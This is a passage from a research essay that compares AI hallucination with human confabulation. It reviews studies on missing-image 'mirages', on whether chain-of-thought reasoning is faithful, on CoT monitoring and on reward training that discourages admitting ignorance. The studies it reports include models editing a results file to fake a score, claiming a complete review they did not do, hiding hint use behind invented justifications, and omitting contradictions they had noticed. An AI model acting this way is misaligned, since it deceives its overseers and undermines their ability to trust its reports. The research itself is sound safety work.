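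*Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a man whose first stroke left him able to perceive only light. He did not deny his loss of sight then, but he began to deny it five years later, after another stroke left him completely blind. This case also suggests that denial requires a second fault besides blindness, although the more severe blindness might itself have caused the denial.

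These patients are relevant to the idea that missing information makes models confabulate. Most people who go blind in this way say that they cannot see, and many amnesic patients say that they cannot remember. In people, missing information leads to confabulation only when something else has also gone wrong.

### Pictures that nobody sent

Researchers run the equivalent test on a model by asking about an image they have left out. OpenAI did this in 2025 with CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. *Introducing GPT-5* presented the result as evidence that GPT-5 is more honest than o3. Four months later, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1.

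Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions in 20 categories about non-existent images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They counted a "mirage" whenever a model described the image without any sign of doubt. Two other studies mostly used smaller open models. *To See or To Please* (2026) replaced the image with a blank one. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, used blank images and real images unrelated to the question.

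| Test | Model | Answered as if the image were there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | o3 | 86.7% |
| | GPT-5 | 9% |
| OpenAI, December 2025, lenient output rules | GPT-5.1 | 34.1% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 54% |
| The same, strict output rules | GPT-5.1 | 34.3% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 88.8% |
| Asadi and colleagues, question only | Leading models, on average | Over 60% |
| The same, with the usual test instructions | Most of these models | 90–100% |
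| *To See or To Please* | Nine models | 1.1–99.4% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Ten models | 45–88% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the questions and graders differ. Still, confabulation is common in models, whereas in people it is a rare disorder.

OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's high rate to the model prioritizing prompt rules such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room for saying that the image is missing. But GPT-5.1's rate was the same with strict and lenient rules, and GPT-5.2 still answered more than half of the questions when the rules were lenient, so the required format explains only some of GPT-5.2's high rate.

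Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. The model often answered "normal" and sometimes gave no diagnosis, but overall it named illnesses more often. These included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a photograph of a mole fails to upload, the user may read that it shows cancer. A theory that explains confabulation by pleasant wishes would predict mostly normal results.

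Ahmed and colleagues explain both the behaviour and its gloomy content by the training data. A model learns from questions paired with images, and the image is never missing. What the model should do without one is therefore something that training never scores. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages over the images that such a question usually comes with:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ_v p(v | question) · p(answer | question, v)

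Here v is a possible image. This is Gao's formula for an imitator, with the missing image replacing what the writer knew. Most published medical images show something wrong, so the most likely image for a question about a mole shows a diseased mole.

Training may not even teach a model to rely on the image when there is one. Ahmed and colleagues prove that if the question nearly determines the answer, the best model that ignores images has only a slightly higher loss than the best model overall. The difference equals the information that the image adds. Suppose that 90% of questions asking whether there is a fracture have the answer "yes", and that the X-ray always shows the answer. Ignoring the X-ray then raises the lowest possible loss by 0.33, compared with 0.69 if the answers were split evenly between "yes" and "no". This may be why the models that Asadi and colleagues tested on six standard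 sets of image questions kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images.

Adding the missing examples helped, as it should if their absence is the cause. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models on questions with blank or unrelated images, paired with replies that declined to answer. The rate of mirages fell to between 3% and 18%. General training in refusing had no such effect. However, the models sometimes also declined when the right image was there, in 3.5% to 25% of cases across four training runs of one model.

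### Noticing and not mentioning it

In Hirstein's account, a patient confabulates because the check fails. *To See or To Please* looked for the check in its nine models by training a probe at every layer to tell a blank image from a real one. The probes succeeded throughout, even though some of the models answered nearly every question about the blank image. The models' activations therefore contained the information that the image was missing. This doesn't prove that the models use this information, but it rules out the simplest comparison with Anton's syndrome, in which the model would have no trace of the missing image.

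Neurologists use *anosognosia* for the inability to recognise one's own disability, and the rarer term *anosodiaphoria* for knowing about the disability but being indifferent to it. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) applies the second term to models that had to find contradictions between the sections of a document. Working alone, the models reported the contradictions. As part of a larger system of agents, they acknowledged a contradiction in their own words, then left it out of the report they delivered. The paper doesn't claim that the models feel indifference, and says that only observing the training could explain the omission.

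That description fits many of the cases better than Hirstein's. Claude Opus 5 had a record of which files it had opened and still claimed to have done a complete review. In such cases the model has the information, and the failure occurs when it has to report it.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Mirage Probes* that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from clues in the question, or it may build something like a false image internally and describe that, which would be closer to the case of A.M. and the green hat. Their probes could distinguish replies that seemed to depend on the image from replies that didn't, and worked best on radiology questions, whose wording contains few clues. But they ran the probes while a real image was present, so the results can't show that a false one forms when it is absent.

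The newest models are better at saying when they lack evidence, at least when the test offers that option. *EarthRecord* (2026) gave models questions about satellite images and accepted "insufficient evidence" as an answer. On the 12 questions for which this was correct, each asked three times, ten models chose it in at least 30 of 36 runs. Kimi K2.5 chose it in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5. However, GPT-6 Astra also declined 39% of the questions about recognising things in the images. In most of these cases it had not looked at an image, so it had no grounds for saying that the evidence was insufficient. It declined 25 of these questions every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of those 25 right every time.

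### What patients have lost and models may never have had

The clinical theories explain how a working system breaks down. The psychiatrist had spent a lifetime distinguishing memories from present duties before an artery burst. A base model, as far as the injection experiments show, has never had a comparable ability, and later training adds only a limited and unreliable ability to notice trouble. The clinical theories try to identify which part of a patient's brain is damaged, but they don't explain why training would build a comparable part in a model.

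Patients' confabulations are also more stable than models'. The psychiatrist and the lawyer held to their beliefs for as long as the damage lasted, and acted on them even when this caused them trouble. Models often retract theirs at once. Gemini apologised to Karpathy, and GPT-5.1 admitted, when pressed, that its secret word was role-play. A doctor would hesitate to call something a belief if a patient gave it up so easily. There are exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept returning to its claim of a saboteur in the AI Village, but it had notes that preserved its old complaints, which a patient with amnesia does not have.

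A researcher can also change a model's behaviour without damaging the model. The small DeepSeek model refused with its reasoning switched off and confabulated with it switched on, and GPT-5.2's rate of mirages rose by 35 points under a stricter output format. In contrast, telling a healthy person to answer with a single number would not cause Anton's syndrome.

The comparison with patients still helps in weighing the competing explanations. Fluency lets patients produce a story, but healthy people are just as fluent and mostly don't confabulate, so the decisive fault in humans is a failure to check the story. To the extent that models are like people, this supports the self-monitoring explanation. But the two factors are harder to separate in models, because the imitation training that makes them fluent also fails to teach them to check what they say.

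### Hallucination, confabulation or guess?

The choice between "hallucination" and "confabulation" matters because each word implies a cause. A hallucination is a false perception, and a model that invents a court case has not perceived anything. *Confabulation* gives this as one reason to prefer the word in its title. The others are that "hallucination" may stigmatise people with mental illness, and that healthy people also confabulate, for instance when they fill in details of a story. (Split-brain patients and the subjects of choice-blindness experiments are better-known examples of confabulation.) The paper acknowledges that both words compare a program to a psychiatric patient.

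*Confabulation* also reports scores from a classifier that rated how much replies in three datasets resembled stories. The false or unsupported replies scored higher on average. In two of the datasets the gap was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but people wrote all the replies in one of them and some of the replies in the other. In the third, where ChatGPT wrote the false replies, the gap was only 0.02. So the evidence that invention and storytelling go together is stronger for people than for models.

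"Confabulation" has become a loose term too. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) uses "provoked confabulation" for the answers of one healthy volunteer who wrote whatever came to mind in response to 212 questions. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, for example, the volunteer might describe the repair of misfolded proteins. The volunteer was knowingly guessing at a researcher's request, unlike a patient such as MG, who has no idea that he is answering beyond his knowledge.

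Scott Alexander prefers "guess" for models as well, and the word has the advantage of naming a cause. A result from Asadi and colleagues complicates this. When they told GPT-5.1 that the images were missing and asked it to guess the best answer, it did worse than when they just asked the questions and let it describe images that weren't there. On one test, MMMU-Pro, it was more accurate with the imaginary images in 23 subject categories and less accurate in only five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if there were an image uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. The instruction to guess may also just have made GPT-5.1 more cautious, and they compared the two conditions only on this model.

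"Guess" also suits an invented date better than an invented reason, such as Claudius's April Fools' prank.

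## Are the reasons a model gives the ones that produced its answer?

Healthy people often give false reasons for their own choices, though they rarely invent a colleague or a day at the office. Psychologists have documented these false reasons in experiments since the 1970s. Their results matter for language models because models imitate text in which people often explain themselves.

### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

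Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient, P.S., after surgeons had treated his epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of his brain. After this surgery, each half sees only the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak. The researchers flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to the left half and a snowy scene to the right, then asked P.S. to point to pictures that matched. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

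The half of P.S.'s brain that answered knew about the claw and could see the shovel, but it had never seen the snow. He could have said he had no idea why his left hand had chosen a shovel. Instead he gave a reason that fitted the claw and the shovel.

People with intact brains do this too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson review many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. In another, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs raised the rate of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average.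 The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people are asked why they chose something, they often apply a general theory of why anyone would choose it instead of looking inward. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who had only heard a description of an experiment gave much the same reasons as the participants.

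In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% when counting those who later said they had suspected something. One participant praised the earrings of the woman in the swapped photograph, although the woman they had really chosen wore none. The researchers found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones.

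This changes the imitation argument a little. A historian who writes down the date of a church knows something the model doesn't, but a shopper who explains a choice of stockings in a review may not know the cause either. A model that imitates such reviews learns to answer "why" questions with a plausible reason, whether or not anyone knows the real one. The experiments don't show that most reasons people give are false, since the researchers picked situations where the cause was hard to notice. Someone who took an umbrella because the forecast was bad can usually say so.

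### Slipping a model the answer

A reason is faithful if it matches what actually produced the answer. To test this, AI researchers use much the same method as Nisbett and Wilson. They change one thing in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it:

disclosure rate = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers changed by the hint)

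*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the ideal as a chain in which the prompt affects the reasoning and the reasoning affects the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful if the prompt can also affect the answer without going through the written reasoning.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples of multiple-choice questions, with the options rearranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions and wrote explanations that supported it without mentioning the pattern. Biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Even *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a blog post that disputes many conclusions drawn from such tests, accepts that this one refutes the simple picture in which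 the question leads to reasoning and the reasoning leads to an answer.

Many researchers still assume that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) surveyed papers that use chains of thought and found that 16 of the 42 on medical AI presented these chains as a way to interpret the model.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which, unlike the models in Turpin's study, had long private reasoning. Some prompts mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and others hid the answer in false metadata. Another kind told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer and left it to decide whether to use it.

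When a hint changed its answer, Claude mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. A tendency to hide embarrassing facts could explain why R1's rate was lower for these hints, but not why Claude's was higher.

The unfaithful reasoning was on average much longer than the faithful reasoning, so the models weren't leaving out the hints to save space. Faithfulness was also lower on harder questions. Similarly, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found, using a different measure, that models tended to be less certain of their less faithful answers, although these answers were not consistently more likely to be wrong. A model that is lost may therefore be especially likely to give a reason that had little to do with its answer.

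In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. Often they made up a case for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, a question asks which of four things increases the risk of cancer, a hint points to fish, and the model writes a long argument that fish causes cancer. P.S. defended the shovel in the same way, but the half of his brain that spoke had not seen the snow, while the model had been given the hint.

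### Twelve open models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each type of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. The table combines all 12 models' results for the hints given in words.

| Hint | Answers changed | Share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
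| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| It appears as the answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it by breaking into a database | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

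These models seem much more open than the two that Anthropic tested, but the studies aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed. The judge also makes a large difference. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a method that began by searching for phrases such as "professor believes" found one in 97.3%. Presumably many models mentioned the professor but claimed to have reached the answer independently.

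The model acknowledged the hint about an earlier conversation least often. This hint makes a claim about the model's own past, which the model can't check. It changed only 11% of the answers, and the model didn't acknowledge it in nearly two thirds of those cases. However, a model may sometimes switch to the hinted option for an unrelated reason, and such switches would make up a larger share of the changes when there are few of them.

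Young also searched the private reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. That may be too strong, because the prompt asked them only to select an answer. Still, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint, even when the model mentioned it in its reasoning.

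### The same answer to opposite questions

Because hints are artificial, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for false reasons without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and asked each question ten times. A model that answers "no" to both must be wrong about one of them.

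In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no", correctly, because a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. When asked the reverse, whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have said "yes", but it often answered "no" again, this time arguing that the places are on different continents and so neither is meaningfully south of the other. In 200 attempts at each question, it said "no" 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

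Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" and then produced an argument to support it. In other pairs, models changed the facts, for instance by giving the same film two different release dates.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%, while DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed a small amount of reasoning, had only two such pairs, or 0.04%. These models are all old now, and the better ones rarely made this mistake even then.

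Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, invented reasons at a rate of 3.25%, compared with 2.09% for a related version trained to follow instructions. Learning to imitate text is therefore enough to produce this behaviour, and later training may have reduced it slightly in this case. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, it declined some questions because it lacked information, but with up to 64,000 tokens it wrote more about those questions and ended up inventing grounds for a "yes" or a "no".

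The contradictions may instead arise because changing the order of the names changes which facts a model recalls. The reasons it gives may then be the ones that produced its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely, because they could partly detect the leaning in the model's activations before the reasoning began. They accept that they haven't settled whether the leaning or the recall of facts came first.

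### Does a model know its reasons better than an outsider?

The outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's review explained people's choices about as well as the people themselves did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on models. They first collected odd behaviour from ordinary prompts and found its causes by experiment.

For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 to one less than its first input, then adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

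In another case, a model needed a file that wasn't there and made up a file name because it had been told to reply with "NO other text" besides the command. Without that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The instruction didn't allow it to say so, much like the strict output rules when GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing images.

Karvonen and colleagues then showed models their own transcripts and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed what they did. Training on the results of earlier experiments made two Qwen models much better at answering, and about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no information about them beyond the same transcripts.

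To test whether a model can explain itself better than an outsider can, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that the models used information an outsider lacked. The models were small and the test concerned the effects of words in the prompt, so the result doesn't contradict the concept-injection experiments, in which some models could detect a change to their activations. But when a model like these explains why it misread a program, its explanation deserves about as much trust as a well-informed outsider's.

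### Carrying the one

In most of these tests, researchers infer the real cause from changes in behaviour. Anthropic observed some of it directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same method that revealed the known-entity features. Its researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and traced how it reached 95.

The model used two processes at the same time. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit exactly. Suppose the estimate is about 92. Since 6 and 9 make 15, the last digit must be 5, so the answer is 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

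When someone asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method gives the right answer, but the model hadn't used it.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It had to develop its own method to predict sums correctly in its training text, and no text describes that method. But it could learn to predict explanations from what people write, and people write about carrying the one. This is the clearest evidence so far for the imitation argument, because only the explanation comes from human writing. The model would have given the same explanation if it had added in some third way.

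It is also a mild case. A person who asks how to get 95 may just want a method that works. The model supplied one, and it may have treated the question as a request for one. The model had already given its answer, so the false account did not affect the sum.

### Working back from the answer

False reasoning is more harmful when it helps to produce the answer. Anthropic gave the same model problems that involved the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. Its output sometimes described doing the calculation anyway, but the researchers found no trace of one inside the model. For an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found features for the square root of 64, so the written step matched a step inside the model.

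The researchers then added a wrong answer that the user had supposedly found. The model sometimes worked backwards from this answer, looking for steps that would lead to it. Suppose the problem is to multiply a cosine by five, and the user suggests 4. Since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8, a model can write that the cosine is 0.8, multiply by five and appear to confirm the user's result. A reader who checks only the multiplication won't find the error.

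In the addition example, the model had a sound method but described a different one. In the cosine example, it had no method and only described one. The user's hint determined the steps, but the model presented them as an independent check of the hint.

Imitation could also be part of why the model works backwards. Textbook writers usually know the answer before they start writing a solution, so the model's training data contains many derivations that lead straight to the right answer. Agreement with the user's suggestion might equally come from training that rewards pleasing replies. The tracing shows that the model worked backwards, but not how it learned to do so.

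### What a model can put into words

If a model can't describe how it adds, the relevant activity may be somewhere its descriptions can't draw on. Anthropic's researchers examined this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) by looking for activity inside Claude models that was ready to be put into words, whether or not the model was about to use those words.

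Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes, now or later. Let h be the activations at that layer and h_final those at the last layer, from which the model predicts tokens. The researchers averaged the effect over a thousand texts and converted it into a score for each token:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

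Here W turns final activations into token scores, norm rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. The researchers call the part of the activity the lens picks out the J-space. Typically about 25 of its word patterns are active at once, and together they explain under 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

The model's reports depend heavily on the J-space. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the answer. When they replaced it with "rugby", the model said "rugby". They also split representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they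 swapped the outside part.

Some skills don't use the J-space. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

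A test with line lengths is closer to the addition example. The model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke its own lines in about the right place. This requires tracking the number of characters, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there, and the model answered 46. When they replaced the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, the answer changed to 65, but the same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

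So a model can use information without having it in a form it can report. A question was enough to bring the count into the J-space. But the method behind a sum is a process, not a single number like the count, and the lens reveals only separate words. On a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space before the answer, 49, so a model might be able to report those. The researchers did not use the lens on 36 + 59. If the estimate and the last digit come from practised processes like the one that breaks lines, the model would have no access to them when someone asks how it added.

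This supports the missing-information explanation, though here the missing facts are about the model's own workings. It still doesn't explain why the model describes carrying the one instead of saying that it can't tell how it added. The J-space is present in base models, so the ability to put some internal activity into words doesn't depend on later training. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), later training gives the J-space the assistant's point of view and some signs of self-monitoring. For example, when Claude plays a character, words such as "fictional" become active in the J-space.

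Sometimes the J-space contains more than the model reports. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's score but edited the results file instead. As it wrote the false figures, the word "manipulation" was active in the J-space. A single word doesn't prove an intention, but this case looks less like confabulation than the addition example does, because the model apparently had the relevant concept in a form it could have reported.

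The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it doesn't show how those concepts relate to each other. Some of its readings make no sense to the researchers, who also can't predict which tasks will use the J-space.

### Incomplete or false?

A reason can be true but incomplete. If a friend says she took the train because it was raining, she hasn't lied by leaving out the price of petrol. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise this objection to the hint tests, arguing that when a model's account doesn't mention the hint, this may show only that the account is incomplete. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of operations, so any short account in words has to omit most of it.

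In tests of three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful by the usual measure. Replacing the unfaithful reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so the reasoning had affected some answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For Gemma-3-4b with the professor hint, the figure was close to 90% with 16 responses. They take this as a sign that the model was selecting what to include and would mention the professor if sampled enough times.

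That result is weaker than it sounds. If a model mentions the hint 13% of the time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The model can evidently mention the professor, but a user normally sees only one response, and most responses would leave the professor out. Extra attempts hardly helped with hints in metadata or with black squares that marked the right answer.

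The objection works best against tests that look only for the hint. It doesn't apply to the argument that fish causes cancer, the salt flat that is south of nothing, the cosine that was never calculated, or the made-up reasons for omitting Einstein that Hao and colleagues collected. In each case, the model stated something false instead of the real cause.

### Reasoning that has to be written down

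A model can follow a simple hint without writing out any reasoning, because it can read off the answer at once. METR suspected that a hint's influence would be hidden much less often if the model needed written reasoning to use it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports a test of this with mathematics questions that the models had failed to solve in all ten attempts. Each prompt included a clue to the answer, and many clues took some work to use. In one, the answer was 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

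METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't have used the clue without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model may have both hidden its steps and failed to mention the clue. Another model, which read the reasoning without seeing the clue, detected the use of a clue in 99.3% of cases and cleared 96.2% of the runs that had none.

However, the models' reasoning didn't reliably mention that they were using a clue, even a difficult one. METR counted the reasoning as faithful in a relaxed sense if it showed the main steps. In its invented example, a model works out 7 + 8 × 2 correctly but writes that the numbers came to it in a dream. The relaxed standard accepts this because the arithmetic is genuine, even though the explanation of where it came from is false. That is sensible for someone who wants to catch a model cheating, but the dream is the kind of invented reason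 at issue here.

In the 2026 post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint gave the answer directly, while a complex one might give it as the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting A as 0. X is then 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the answer is C.

With simple hints, every model chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5, so newer models still have the problem. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed the hint generally wrote out the calculation. Some models may have ignored the complex hints because they took too much effort to use, which would also keep the difference low.

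This protection could shrink as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could already multiply multi-digit numbers without written reasoning, which most of the other models couldn't do. But so far, no model has silently followed a hint more than 30% of the time on any type of task, even when it could have worked out the hint without writing out the steps. Dhoot suspects that later training encourages models to write their steps down, and warns that different training could remove the habit.

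Inventing an excuse takes little reasoning. Claudius didn't need to calculate anything to blame an April Fools' prank, and neither did o3 to blame the clipboard. Neither task would have forced the model to write out the real cause, so the reassuring results on difficult clues don't apply to these cases.

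## Does training by reward make models less willing to admit ignorance?

Imitation is not the only way a model could learn to bluff. The main rival explanation is that developers reward guessing. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a guess has a probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

guess: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

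So guessing beats admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the right answer. In the earlier example of 400 strangers' birthdays, a model that guessed every time would get about one right and the other 399 wrong, but it would still rank above a model that admitted its ignorance every time and scored zero.

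Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used benchmarks, or standard tests, score "I don't know". Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give it no credit, including SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. The exception, WildBench, can give it partial credit. Four of the ten use a language model to mark answers, which may occasionally accept a bluff as correct and so increases the advantage of guessing.

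In OpenAI's post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The comparison doesn't show why the models differ, because OpenAI changed more than one thing between them.

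A benchmark doesn't train a model, so the argument also depends on the assumption that developers tune their models to do well on these tests. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common kind of training that uses maths problems and other tasks whose answers a program can check. The result of the check determines the reward, so the model is trained under the same marking scheme as the benchmarks.

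If a model never solves a certain problem, a guess and an "I don't know" both get no reward, so training on that problem doesn't favor guessing. Training favors guessing on problems where a guess sometimes succeeds. RLVR would therefore make a model bluff about questions that have no answer only if the habit of guessing carried over from questions that do.

### Maths problems with a piece missing

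In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether training by reward makes models less willing to admit ignorance. They used reinforcement learning to train four Qwen and Llama models, two of them base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. They rewarded only right answers, although every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

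The researchers then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions. One had 600 maths word problems, and another had 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. For the third, a language model had altered competition problems, mostly by removing something essential or making it vague, and people had checked 246 of the results.

In one competition problem, a blackboard shows consecutive whole numbers starting with 1. Someone erases one number, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number. Without the condition that the numbers start with 1, the problem has no single answer. Given this version, a reward-trained model assumed, with no basis in the problem, that there had been 18 numbers, and answered 37. That answer fits the remaining conditions, but so does 7, the answer to the original problem.

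All four models declined far fewer questions after reward training, including the two that had previously only been pretrained. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 30% of the word problems to declining 8%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended up declining at most 1% of any set. But none of the models had declined often before training, with averages between 0% and 20% across the three sets.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the word problems. This is strong evidence that the reward matters, because the models and the training method were unchanged. It also means that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce bluffing. However, the smallest model still declined only 4% of the word problems.

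Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on maths. But all the answerable questions in the tests were about maths, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored just as well.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different experiment. It found that, across several models and datasets, the size of the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

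### Raters who mark down doubt

Chat models also learn from people's opinions of their replies, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose between replies, and developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. The reward model then scores the chat model's practice replies. If raters dislike hedging, the chat model will learn not to hedge, even if nobody intended that.

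In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a public reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. To separate confidence from correctness, they made each reply only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", with no city after it, so none could be right or wrong. On average, plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hesitant ones scored −1.86.

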